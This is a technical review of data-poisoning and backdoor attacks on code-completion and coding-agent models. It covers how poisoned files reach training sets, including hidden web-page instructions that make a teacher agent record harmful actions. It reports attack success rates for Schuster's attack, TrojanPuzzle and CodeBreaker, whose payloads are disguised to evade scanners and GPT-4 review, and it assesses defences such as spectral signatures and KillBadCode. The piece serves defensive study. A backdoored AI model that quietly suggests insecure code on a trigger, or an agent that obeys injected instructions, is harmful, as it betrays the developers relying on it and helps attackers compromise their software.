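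Account names on sharing sites can change hands too. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name followed by the model's name, and many scripts fetch models by that label alone. *Model Namespace Reuse*, from the Unit 42 research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker can exploit this. When an author deletes an account, somebody else can register the same name and upload a different model under the old label, as SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains. Unit 42 was writing about models, but datasets on the site have labels of the same form, so they may be vulnerable to the same attack.

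### Model-written examples, agent sessions and contractors

When a team has another model write its examples, outsiders submit nothing directly, but they can still influence what that model reads. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with recorded agent sessions. As with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger "teacher" model often produces the sessions for a cheaper one, here by using websites and software tools. An attacker who owns a website can hide instructions in a page, along with the text that will serve as the trigger. If the teacher follows the instructions, the recording pairs the trigger with a harmful action, and fine-tuning teaches the cheaper model that pairing. In one experiment, this produced 200 poisoned sessions out of 4,000.

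The hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, an attack that plants commands in material a model will read. An ordinary prompt injection affects the session in which the model reads it, but here the behaviour persists in the new model's weights. The attacker never needs access to the dataset.

Filters that keep only successful sessions may not help, since an agent can finish its task and still do something harmful along the way. The attacker needs to know which commands the agent's software accepts, because it rejects all others, but this information is often public. Getting the teacher to visit the right page is harder, and Boisvert and colleagues imagine an attacker with many websites for this. For a coding agent, a public repository or its documentation could probably serve the same purpose.

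Contractors have more direct access. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that the feasibility of doing this in practice is "less well studied" than that of poisoning the public web. A dishonest contractor would not have to buy stars or guess which websites an agent will visit. But the customer knows who supplied the data and can inspect samples, which makes the attack riskier for the attacker than an anonymous upload.

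A company's own code is probably the hardest source for an outsider to add to. Schuster and colleagues observe that companies commonly trace each line of production code to a named developer and have coworkers review it. Reviewers may look less closely at open-source code that an employee copies in. User logs are much easier to add to. If a company trains on its users' prompts and the suggestions they accept, anyone who opens an account can contribute examples, and an attacker with many accounts could contribute a lot. The company can limit this by capping how many examples it takes from each account.

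### What attack studies assume

Most studies of poisoned code models assume an attacker as limited as the one Aghakhani and colleagues describe. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture and cannot change the training process or the prompts that developers later type.

Assuming that the attacker has no access to training is realistic, since writing to a public source doesn't require any. The assumption about architecture may underestimate what the attacker knows. Schuster and colleagues needed only a rough idea of how a product worked, such as whether it took comments into account, and learned this by trying it out. Because so many teams now start from Qwen, an attacker can also guess the base model and download it to rehearse the attack. The attacker still cannot see the victim's training settings or repeat the attack on the same training run.

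For an autocomplete tool, it is also reasonable to assume that the attacker cannot control prompts. Schuster and colleagues therefore used ordinary coding situations as triggers, such as the point where a programmer chooses an encryption mode. To target one victim, they used text that already appears at the top of the victim's files, such as a company's copyright notice. The assumption is too strict for some other products. Ye and colleagues consider models that check code for defects, where the attacker may have written the code being checked and can put the trigger in it. A coding agent also takes in text from strangers when it reads web pages and other people's repositories.

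The least realistic assumption is usually that the poisoned examples arrive in the intended number. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* used the same mix as Aghakhani and colleagues, with 160 poisoned files out of 80,000. The researchers picked the clean files at random from a pool of 432,243 and added the poisoned ones afterwards. A real attacker would have to put files into the pool and hope that the team doing the fine-tuning picked them. By simple proportion, the pool would need about 870 poisoned files for 160 to end up in the sample on average. The files would also have to differ from each other, or a filter for duplicates would remove most of them. This is possible, since one repository can hold that many files, but it is harder than the 0.2% poisoning rate suggests.

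The same studies may also make the attack harder in one respect than it would be in practice. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* kept the files used to build the poison separate from the clean training files. As the paper acknowledges, a real attacker and developer may well use the same public repositories, so the attacker could study much of the victim's data in advance.

### Has it happened?

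There appears to be no confirmed public case of a code model poisoned through its fine-tuning data. Many news reports about "poisoned" AI software describe attacks that don't involve training a model on bad examples, most often malicious packages, which do harm when someone installs or runs them. For example, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents stole login credentials whenever Python started. *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* (404 Media) reports that hackers put malware into Microsoft's GitHub repositories to steal credentials from people who opened them with AI coding tools, and that Microsoft shut down more than 70 repositories.

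People also confuse two kinds of tampering with models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between malware hidden in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file, and a backdoor in the weights, which changes only what the model produces. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against hidden malware, but they can't detect a backdoor because it contains no malicious program.

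Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an attacker using autonomous AI agents uploaded a dataset that exploited flaws in the site's processing software and ran code on its servers. The attacker then stole credentials and moved into several internal systems. The attack did not depend on anyone training on the dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models or datasets, but an intruder with enough access to such a site might be able to alter datasets from trusted authors.

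The only account of an actual poisoned code dataset is unconfirmed. In Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, an unnamed author claims to have uploaded 1,000 clean Python examples and 50 poisoned ones in October 2025, under a description copied from a popular dataset. The author says the dataset had been downloaded 2,400 times by March 2026, and that Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of the author reporting it in April. Since the dataset is gone, outsiders cannot check the story. Even if it is true, the downloads do not show that anyone trained a model on the data, and the author does not know of a model that learned the backdoor.

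The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful attack produces the kind of insecure code that models and programmers write anyway, and Souly and colleagues note that normal tests can miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. Anyone who suspected an attack would need the original fine-tuning set, which companies rarely publish. The public sources may also have been deleted. Public activity records don't store file contents, so He and colleagues could analyse only the names of most deleted repositories. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning in two image collections and found none, but they could check only because they had the original images, or numerical summaries of them, to compare with later downloads.

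Attacks may also be rare because criminals have quicker methods. A malicious package can steal credentials on the day someone installs it. A poisoned dataset helps an attacker only if a team trains on it, a developer accepts the insecure suggestion, and the attacker finds the finished program. Coding agents could make this process much shorter, since they run commands themselves. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft research post, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

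## How do poisoned examples change what a model suggests?

Ordinary training treats whichever token comes next in a file as the right answer, so a poisoned example that contains an insecure choice makes the model more likely to suggest the same choice in similar files. Schuster and colleagues seem to have been the first to show this for suggestions in other people's code, in a study posted online in 2020 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021. Their models are now small and old, but researchers still use the attack as a baseline.

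Two other groups studied backdoors in code models at about the same time, but their attackers also changed the code given to the finished model. Schuster and colleagues instead relied on triggers that programmers write without the attacker's involvement, at points in a program where they have to make a security decision.

The main example is the choice of encryption mode. A cipher such as AES encrypts data in blocks of fixed size, and the mode determines how it handles successive blocks. ECB mode encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of data produce identical ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can see the repetition. CBC mode avoids this by mixing each block with the previous one. In Python, the programmer selects the mode with a single name, `MODE_ECB` or `MODE_CBC`, and the program runs with either.

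The study used two more payloads. One was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections whose Python name closely resembles that of a safe option. The other was a low iteration count for turning a password into an encryption key, which reduces the computation needed to guess the password.

### One poisoned file against one clean file

In one test program, the clean model gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8% at the point where the programmer picks the encryption mode. These are shares among the AES module's options only, because Schuster and colleagues filtered out everything else, as an autocomplete product would.

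Before a model gives probabilities, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$, and then converts the scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives how the cross-entropy loss changes with each score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the token that follows and 0 for all others. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the change in a score is proportional to $y_i - p_i$. The right token's score rises in proportion to the total probability the model gave to the other tokens.

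| | Poisoned file, where ECB follows | Clean file, where CBC follows |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave that token | 3.8% | 91.7% |
| Loss | 3.27 | 0.09 |
| Push on that token's score | 0.96 upwards | 0.08 upwards |
| Push on the other mode's score | 0.92 downwards | 0.04 downwards |

At first, the poisoned file changes the model over eleven times as much as the clean file does, because the model already predicts what the clean file contains.

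This advantage shrinks as the attack succeeds. Once ECB has a probability of 90%, another poisoned file pushes its score up by only 0.1, while a clean file pushes it down by 0.9. Suppose that the choice is ECB in a share $q$ of all the training files that pick a mode, and that the model currently gives ECB a probability of $p$. The average push on ECB's score is then

$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p$$

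The score rises until $p$ equals $q$. If nothing else in the files helps the model tell the examples apart, and training goes on long enough, the probability it assigns to ECB ends up equal to ECB's share of the examples.

The attacker's files therefore only have to outnumber the clean files that make the same choice, and there may be very few of those. In the training data of Schuster and colleagues, about 56 of the 2,800 repositories (2%) contained code that selects an AES mode. The researchers added 800 poisoned files, and after training, the model gave ECB an average probability of 88.2%. In another test, they balanced insecure examples with secure ones and the probability was around 50%, as the formula predicts. The rule is only rough, though. The low iteration count reached an average of only 24.5%, perhaps because a number has many more alternatives than a mode.

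### From one file to others, and from one token to the next

Training on a file also changes the model's predictions for files that were not in the training data, because the model uses the same weights for every prediction. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula by Ren and Sutherland for this effect. After one small training step on a file $x$, the change in the model's prediction for another file $x'$ is roughly the product of the size of the step, the push described above, and how much the predictions for $x$ and $x'$ depend on the same weights. (A further factor accounts for the probabilities having to add up to one.) The overlap in weights should be large for two files that both set up AES encryption, and small between one of those and a file that sorts a list.

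Most insecure code is longer than one token, but whether a poisoned model writes it depends mainly on the first token where it differs from the secure version. An experiment in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers used Schuster's attack and several later ones to poison versions of Code Llama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, at poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. They then appended the first token of the payload, the insecure code, to ordinary prompts with no added trigger. They recovered the whole payload from 82 of 84 poisoned models. This suggests that the trigger mostly affects whether the model starts the payload, and that the rest follows easily once it has. The result isn't an attack success rate, because the researchers supplied the first token themselves.

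A suggestion can also affect later ones in the same file. Schuster and colleagues noticed that when a program selects an encryption mode twice, once for encrypting and once for decrypting, the model usually repeats the programmer's first choice. A developer who accepts ECB once will probably see it suggested again.

### Results for GPT-2 and Pythia

Schuster and colleagues attacked two kinds of model. One was GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI with over 100 million weights. They trained it on code, reusing only the general pre-trained version's numbers for individual tokens, so this was closer to training from scratch than to fine-tuning. The other was Pythia, an older type of network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. Pythia processes a program's grammatical structure instead of its text and predicts only names that follow a dot, such as the mode in `AES.MODE_CBC`, so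 it cannot suggest an iteration count.

Each model was attacked in two ways. For data poisoning, the poisoned files were added to the training data and a new model was trained on everything, with all the payloads in one model. For direct fine-tuning, a form of model poisoning, the attacker takes a finished model and trains it further on the poisoning set alone. The attacker also controls the loss, setting the switch $m_j$ from the earlier notation to 1 only for the token they care about, and can repeat the training as often as needed (5 passes for GPT-2 and 60 for Pythia).

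To test the attacks, Schuster and colleagues took 1,500 files from other repositories and inserted a line that makes the security choice. The table gives the share of these files in which the model's top suggestion was the payload.

| Model and payload | Clean model | After data poisoning | After direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
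| GPT-2, low iteration count | 0.6% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% | 39.5% | 92.7% |

According to the paper's summary of the data poisoning results, several payloads rose from under 3% to over 40%. This understates the effect on GPT-2, where all three payloads ended above 77%. Pythia was harder to poison, and it is unclear why the ECB attack failed on Pythia. The attack did raise the share of files in which ECB was among Pythia's top five suggestions, from 72.8% to 91.8%. This increase means little because only a handful of encryption modes exist, and the clean GPT-2 model already listed ECB among its top five in every test file.

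Poisoning can make a completion the model's top suggestion without making it very probable. After data poisoning, the low iteration count ranked first in 77.4% of files, although its average probability was only 24.5%. A tool that shows only the most likely completion would offer it most of the time, while a tool that samples tokens according to their probabilities would offer it much less often.

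The inserted lines weaken this test because most of the files previously had nothing to do with encryption. Schuster and colleagues also tried three real programs that already contained such choices, and in each the payload's probability rose from between 3.8% and 6.0% to at least 98%. However, all three trials used direct fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who can only publish files.

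Aghakhani and colleagues later ran the same attack on fine-tuned CodeGen models, the setting that matters for specialised code models. Averaged over four payloads, the 350-million-weight model included the insecure code in at least one of ten suggestions for 41.88% of test prompts, and the 2.7-billion-weight model did so for 35.42%. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier, higher ones, because Aghakhani's study used far fewer poisoned files (160, made by copying ten files 16 times each) and payloads several tokens long.

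More training did not strengthen the attack. For the smaller model, the rate after the third pass over the data was 36.88%, below the average for all three passes. Aghakhani and colleagues had expected the reverse, because image classifiers fit poisoned data more closely the longer they train.

Their hardest payload was an unsafe way of building web pages. They attributed this to its rarity. It occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they had collected, compared with 504 times for the path traversal payload, so the base model had been trained on very few examples of it. Competition from clean files may also have contributed. In the part of the collection they searched for material, 1,345 files used the safe way of building pages, while only 88 used the safe function for sending files. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also did well on a third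 payload, unsafe loading of data files, even though 862 files used the safe version.

### Targeting one organisation or developer

The attacker can limit the insecure suggestion to one company, project or person by tying it to text that the victim's files share near the top, such as a copyright notice, an author line or the name of an in-house module. The models in these studies take the file from the top down to the cursor as input, so that input normally includes this text.

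For one of the three real programs, the identifying feature was just an unusual arrangement of blank and comment lines after a standard first line. This arrangement appeared in 0.1% of other repositories. Since only 2% of repositories contain code that chooses an AES mode, Schuster and colleagues estimated that about two files in every 100,000 other repositories would set off the attack by accident.

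To confine the behaviour to files with the company's notice, the poisoning set needs correct examples as well as insecure ones. Every insecure example contains both the notice and the choice of a mode, so a model trained on these alone could lower its loss just as well by suggesting ECB everywhere. The correct examples contain the same choice without the notice, and they use CBC. The notice is then the only difference between the two groups, and suggesting ECB without it results in a high loss. For some attacks the researchers added a third group, which uses other features of the same module correctly. Without this group, the model might suggest an encryption mode wherever the module appears.

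The next table gives the share of files in which the payload was GPT-2's top suggestion after a targeted attack. Before the attacks, every share was below 4%.

| Payload | Data poisoning, targeted files | Data poisoning, other files | Direct fine-tuning, targeted files | Direct fine-tuning, other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 49.5% | 22.0% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| SSLv3 | 46.3% | 25.0% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
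| Low iteration count | 37.7% | 25.4% | 71.5% | 0.1% |

Direct fine-tuning confined the behaviour almost completely to the targeted files. The correct examples made the model safer for other users, lowering the average probability of ECB in their files from 7.7% to 0.3%. If those users had tested the model on their own code, they would have found that it suggested ECB unusually rarely.

Data poisoning was much less precise. The insecure suggestion also appeared in about a quarter of non-targeted files, even though the researchers used 3,000 insecure and 3,000 correct files per attack instead of 800. In Pythia, by contrast, data poisoning made SSLv3 the top suggestion in 96.7% of targeted files and 11.7% of others, while the ECB attack failed in both groups. An attacker who can only publish files will probably affect some files outside the target, which raises the chance that somebody notices.

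Aghakhani and colleagues also tested a targeted attack on a CodeGen model, using a real developer's author line and keeping the original, correct versions of the poisoned files in the training set. After three passes through the training data, Schuster's attack still produced the payload within 50 suggestions for 75% of test prompts, close to the 80% they found without targeting. All of those prompts contained the author line, so the experiment does not show how often other developers would receive the same suggestion.

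### Natural and artificial triggers

Much of the other early work on code models used artificial triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes a progression from dead code, which can never run, to odd names for variables and functions, which are harder to spot. Such triggers are easy to learn because clean files almost never contain them. Nearly every training file with the trigger also has the payload, so $q$ is close to 1 even when there are few poisoned files. Ye and colleagues obtained the same advantage with less conspicuous triggers, using rare but equivalent ways of writing ordinary code, such as a `while` loop where most programmers would use `for`. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was often above 93%, and performance on the main task fell by less than 1%.

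A developer writing a web application has no reason to type an artificial trigger. A natural trigger avoids this problem, but it also appears in clean examples, which counteract the poisoned ones.

Natural triggers also work with models that write code from a request in English. The attack in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) keeps the task description in each poisoned pair and changes only the answer, to insecure code that does the same job, so the request contains no suspicious word to search for. Terms vary between papers. Yan and colleagues use "backdoor" only for attacks with an added trigger and "poisoning" for attacks that ordinary code sets off.

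In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) compared the two types of trigger on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights. The natural trigger was a formatting style. Many teams run a program that automatically adjusts spacing and line breaks, so every file they write has that program's style. Ye and colleagues had ruled out formatting as a trigger because such programs would erase it, but here the program supplies the trigger. The artificial trigger was a fixed phrase. As in the targeted attacks, each insecure example had a secure counterpart without the trigger.

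The attack fine-tuned the model directly using thousands of poisoned examples, so the results don't show what an outsider could do through public data. The model was tested on a flaw called improper input validation. On test programs like those in the training set, it wrote insecure code for 94.9% of prompts with the formatting style and 84.0% of prompts with the phrase. Without the trigger, the rates were 3.2% and 7.8%. On real programs chosen for their relevance to the same flaw, both triggers reached about 90%. On a random sample of real programs, the formatting style reached 46.8% and the phrase only 7.2%. Tran and colleagues think the style is easier to detect because it runs through the whole file.

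*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports similar results for a coding agent poisoned during pre-training. A model with 4 billion weights ran the attacker's command in about 92% of cases when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, and in 10% when it was a rare string placed in an unrelated task. The unrelated task may explain as much of this gap as the rare string does. The file-path trigger also worked for paths that never appeared in the poisoned data.

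### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the change

Poisoning has little effect on a benchmark score because the score averages over many situations, and the trigger appears in few or none of them. If one suggestion in 10,000 is a choice of encryption mode and the poisoned model gets every one wrong, its overall accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues measured how often the name a programmer had used was among the model's top five suggestions. The clean GPT-2 model scored 92.7%, and the poisoned models scored between 92.6% and 92.9%. For Pythia, the clean model scored 88.5% and the poisoned models between 88.5% and 88.8%.

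Average loss is no better at revealing poisoning. In a file of 1,000 tokens, raising the loss on one token by 4 raises the average by only 0.004, and most files do not contain the trigger. Aghakhani and colleagues measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss, on 10,000 Python files and saw no sign that the poison made it worse.

HumanEval scores did not reliably distinguish poisoned models from clean ones either. The benchmark tests short functions, not web pages or database queries. After three training passes, the smaller CodeGen model solved 5.29% of the problems on the first try when poisoned and 4.5% when fine-tuned on clean data. Given 50 tries, the clean version did better, solving 17.68% against 14.63%. With the larger model, the poisoned versions scored higher on 50 tries. Each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points. A team that saw such small differences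 in either direction would have no reason to suspect an attack.

Direct fine-tuning does more damage to the model's other abilities, because the attacker trains it on a narrow set of examples. Pythia's accuracy fell by up to 2 points and GPT-2's by up to 1.6. Tran and colleagues report a loss of less than 5% on HumanEval and a similar test in their headline example, but their detailed results include larger losses. The original model scored 85.4% on HumanEval, and the poisoned versions scored between 73.8% and 82.9%. Someone who downloads the model would still have to compare it with the original to notice the drop, and harmless fine-tuning often lowers scores too.

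Tests close to the trigger detect poisoning more readily. Schuster and colleagues checked how well the poisoned models predicted other names from the same two security modules. The share of correct top suggestions fell from 60% to 50% for AES and from 41% to 29% for SSL. In one targeted attack on GPT-2, it fell from 21% to zero. A tester could have noticed these drops, but only if they already suspected those modules among the thousands that Python programmers use.

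## Can the poison be found in the data before training?

Filters can find poisoned files before training if the files contain a recognisable flaw, a known piece of text or an odd trigger, but researchers have built attacks that avoid each of these. Every filter also discards some clean files, and because poison is so rare, these can outnumber the poisoned files. In the main experiment of Aghakhani and colleagues, 160 of the 80,000 fine-tuning files were poisoned. A filter that wrongly flagged just 1% of the clean files would discard about 800 of them, five times the number of poisoned files. Teams can also control where their data comes from, which doesn't require them to recognise bad code.

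### Scanning for insecure code

Static analysis inspects code for flaws without running it. Semgrep, a widely used tool, compares files with written rules that each describe a known insecure pattern. When Aghakhani and colleagues recreated Schuster's attack with the unsafe way of building web pages as the payload, one existing Semgrep rule found every poisoned file.

Such a scan discards few unpoisoned files when it looks for one flaw. The web page payload is so rare in public code that the rule would discard almost nothing but poisoned files. The path traversal payload was far more common, but it would still appear only about 65 times in a random sample of 80,000 files. Most teams would accept losing 65 files to remove 160 poisoned ones, especially as the lost files may be insecure too.

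Scanning for many flaws at once is less reliable. Improta (2024) recommended static analysis for teams that can't rely on trusted sources alone in *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code*, a position paper without experiments. Improta's follow-up, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested the idea on 1,610 pairs of an English description and a piece of Python code. Of the descriptions, 375 had both a secure and an insecure version of the code. Semgrep, with rules for a wide range of common flaws, missed some of the insecure versions and flagged some safe code. The snippets averaged fewer than 50 tokens, which probably gave the scanner little context.

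A security scanner also can't find poison that isn't a security flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to suggest the company's own libraries instead of a rival's. *Train in Vain* (2026) tests this limit with poison meant to protect code datasets by spoiling them for anyone who trains on them without permission. The poisoned code still works. The researchers ran 33 rules from CodeQL, another scanner, on clean and poisoned versions of 984 examples. The alerts were identical, with 4.3% of each version flagged.

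### Hiding the payload from the scanner

Static analysis tools usually ignore comments and documentation text because that text never runs, but a language model trains on it like any other text. Aghakhani and colleagues exploited this difference in an attack called Covert, which puts the insecure example in documentation text. A defender who knows the payload can still find it by searching the whole file, including the documentation.

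Their second attack, TrojanPuzzle, was also designed to defeat that search, by leaving part of the payload out of the poisoned files. It relies on a language model's ability to copy a word from earlier in a text. Suppose a model trains on many letters in which one that begins "Dear Anna" ends with "Anna's loyal penguin", one that begins "Dear Boris" ends with "Boris's loyal penguin", and so on. The model can learn the pattern instead of the individual names. Given a letter that begins "Dear Carla", it may end with "Carla's loyal penguin", although that phrase was never in its training data. In TrojanPuzzle, the missing part of the payload corresponds to Carla's name. The developer's own file contains it, and the model copies it into the suggestion.

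The main experiment fine-tuned the version of CodeGen that has 350 million weights. The table gives the average attack success rate over four types of flaw and three passes through the data. The last column shows how often the base model produced the same flaws before any fine-tuning, averaged here from the separate figures for each flaw.

| | Payload in plain code | Payload in documentation text | Part of payload never shown | Base model |
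|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 10 suggestions | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% | 3.75% |
| At least one of 50 suggestions | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% | 5.6% |

Moving the payload into documentation text barely reduced the attack's success rate. Hiding part of the payload, as TrojanPuzzle does, halved the success rate at ten suggestions, but it was still over five times the base model's. The pattern was similar for the larger CodeGen model, with 2.7 billion weights, where the success rate at ten suggestions was 34.58% for documentation text and 18.54% for TrojanPuzzle.

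Fine-tuning on clean files alone might also have changed the base model's rates, so the base model is not the ideal comparison. The averages also hide large differences between flaws. Before fine-tuning, the model never produced the web page flaw or the unsafe loading of data files, so any such suggestion afterwards is probably due to the poison. For path traversal, the base model's rate at ten suggestions was already 12.5%. When the researchers continued training for ten passes in that trial, TrojanPuzzle's rate fell to 17.5%. With 40 test prompts, that is seven prompts against the base model's five, a difference too small to be good evidence of an attack.

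TrojanPuzzle also works only if the developer's file contains the missing text. Aghakhani and colleagues chose text that often appears naturally in such files. It was present in 98% of the relevant files for the web page flaw, 92% for unsafe loading and 87.5% for path traversal, but only 37% for the fourth flaw, SQL injection, which lets a visitor's input change a database query.

A team could stop both attacks by removing comments and documentation before fine-tuning, a weakness that *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* points out. But removing them would do a lot of harm to a model that has to follow requests in English, because they are where a code file explains in English what the code does. The same paper also notes that a scanner can catch the insecure code when either attack succeeds, because the model suggests that code in full.

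### Disguising the flaw in working code

The CodeBreaker attack, introduced in this 2024 paper, avoids both weaknesses. The poison is ordinary working code, so removing the documentation doesn't remove it. The flaw is disguised in both the training data and the finished model's suggestions. OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote insecure code until the scanners stopped flagging it, but the code remained insecure in the same way.

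The researchers rewrote code containing 15 types of flaw and ran five scanners on it. They had used three of the scanners to guide the rewriting, and those three missed every version. The other two provide a fairer test because they played no part in the rewriting. SonarCloud missed between 94% and 100% of the versions of each flaw for which it had a rule. CodeQL did somewhat better, catching 18% of the versions of one flaw and 38% of another, but it missed every version of eight others. A scanner that the attacker has not tested against therefore has some value. However, an attacker needs only one version that passes, and attackers can use CodeQL too.

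Language models can also review code for flaws, and GPT-4 caught the undisguised payloads of all the earlier attacks. When the payloads were rewritten further to evade GPT-4, it missed the flaw in 129 of 150 tests. Of 30 flaws disguised this way, Llama 3 caught one and Gemini Advanced caught five. Today's models are much better at security work, so a current reviewer might catch more.

A strict reviewer also flags harmless code. The CodeBreaker team gave GPT-4 40 harmless snippets, each using one of two legitimate Python operations that also appear in some of the disguised payloads. GPT-4 flagged all 20 snippets with one operation and 13 of the 20 with the other. The team suggests instead asking a model whether someone has deliberately made the code hard to read. They think this is promising but did not test it, and they note that programmers sometimes obscure code for honest reasons, such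 as protecting copyright.

The disguise did not make the attack much weaker. The team fine-tuned the small CodeGen model on the usual mix of 80,000 files, with an added phrase as the trigger and the web page flaw as the payload. This table shows how many of 40 test prompts produced the payload in at least one of ten suggestions.

| Payload | After one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
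|---|---|---|---|
| Not disguised | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Disguised from scanners | 25 | 23 | 18 |
| Disguised from scanners and GPT-4 | 23 | 20 | 19 |

When the prompts lacked the trigger phrase, at most one of the 40 led to a disguised payload. The team also copied the setting of Aghakhani and colleagues, in which an ordinary coding situation is the trigger. There, disguised payloads appeared within 50 suggestions for 38% to 41% of prompts, depending on the disguise, which is high given that the base model never produced the flaw in Aghakhani's tests. In the trials with the added phrase, the model with 2.7 billion weights was about as easy to attack as the small one.

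Heavier disguises have drawbacks for the attacker. At least 97% of the payloads that the model wrote in the first two disguises worked. With a third disguise, meant to get past the web version of ChatGPT, the share fell to 85%, partly because the longer code exceeded the length limit for suggestions. Heavily disguised code also looks stranger to a human reader.

### Looking for files that are unusual

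Some checks look for signs of tampering without knowing what an insecure file looks like. The simplest is to remove near-duplicates. This would probably have badly weakened the attacks in the experiments above, because each used many copies of a few poisoned files. Both teams argue that an attacker could get around such a filter by making the copies less alike, but neither tested this. TrojanPuzzle relies on near-identical copies, since the model has to see the same pattern with different words. For the two simpler attacks, Aghakhani and colleagues duplicated files only to make the comparison fair, and they think a real attacker might do better with more files that differ from each other.

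A company might also look for poison aimed at its own programmers. Schuster and colleagues tried this for five targeted attacks, using a program that measures how similar two sets of source files are. On average it matched 42 lines between the target's files and the poisoned ones, and 46 between the target's files and a random set, so it could not distinguish poisoned files from random ones. They expect a search for the company's identifying text, such as its copyright notice, to work much better, though such a search would protect only the companies that someone thinks to search for.

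Other methods look inside the model. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, then records its internal activity (a long list of numbers) for each file. One method, activation clustering, sorts these lists into two groups and treats one group as poisoned. The other, called spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the lists vary most and flags the files that lie furthest out along it:

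$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the list of numbers for file $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average over all files, $v$ is the direction of greatest variation, and $s_i$ is the file's suspicion score. The method assumes that a trigger shared only by the poisoned files will set them apart. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports that earlier researchers had used spectral signatures to detect dead code triggers in simple code models with high success, but that it was unclear whether the method would work on stealthier attacks.

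It worked badly on attacks whose payload is an insecure suggestion. The next table shows results from Schuster and colleagues for GPT-2 and Pythia, and from the CodeBreaker team for CodeGen. The last column applies each error rate to a set of 79,840 clean files and 160 poisoned ones.

| Model and payload | Method | Poisoned files found | Clean files flagged | Clean files lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
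| GPT-2, ECB | Clustering | 86% | 81% | 64,700 |
| GPT-2, ECB | Spectral signatures | 80% | 83.2% | 66,400 |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | Clustering | 100% | 33.6% | 26,800 |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | Spectral signatures | 98% | 20.5% | 16,400 |
| CodeGen, disguised web page flaw | Clustering | 85% | 85% | 67,900 |
| CodeGen, disguised web page flaw | Spectral signatures | 70% | 80% | 63,900 |

In several rows the method is no better than chance, since discarding 85% of the files at random would also remove 85% of the poison. The CodeBreaker figures are rough because they come from only 20 clean and 20 poisoned files, but they agree with the earlier ones for GPT-2. The results for Pythia are better, although few teams could accept losing a fifth of their data. Schuster and colleagues also made the task easier than it would be in practice by letting the defender use some of the attacker's poisoned files to set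 up each method.

This is probably because the poisoned files have little in common apart from an ordinary coding situation, which clean files share. The greatest variation in a code dataset probably comes from other differences, such as the one between web pages and numerical work. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* found the same problem in three smaller models that turn English descriptions into code. Its poison had no added trigger, and neither method could separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

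### Detectors built for code

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, present a detector called KillBadCode that is based on how predictable code is. They train a very simple language model, which predicts each token from the previous three, on a small amount of clean code. Then they delete each token of each suspect file in turn and measure whether the rest becomes easier to predict. For a token $t$ they add up the improvements over the whole dataset:

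$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; H(s) - H(s \setminus t)\big)$$

$H(s)$ is the simple model's cross-entropy on file $s$, and $H(s \setminus t)$ is its cross-entropy after token $t$ is removed. The tokens with the highest totals are the suspected triggers, and the detector removes every file that contains one. The detector has to sum over all the files because an ordinary token can look more suspicious than the real trigger in a single file. Over thousands of files, the trigger stands out because it is out of place nearly every time.

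In 20 tests with 1% of the examples poisoned, the detector found every poisoned example and wrongly flagged an average of 8.3% of the clean ones. On the set of 80,000 files, that would mean losing about 6,600 clean files, which many teams could accept. In one test, using the detector reduced the attack success rate from 99.24% to 33.53%, close to the 30.82% of a model trained on clean data.

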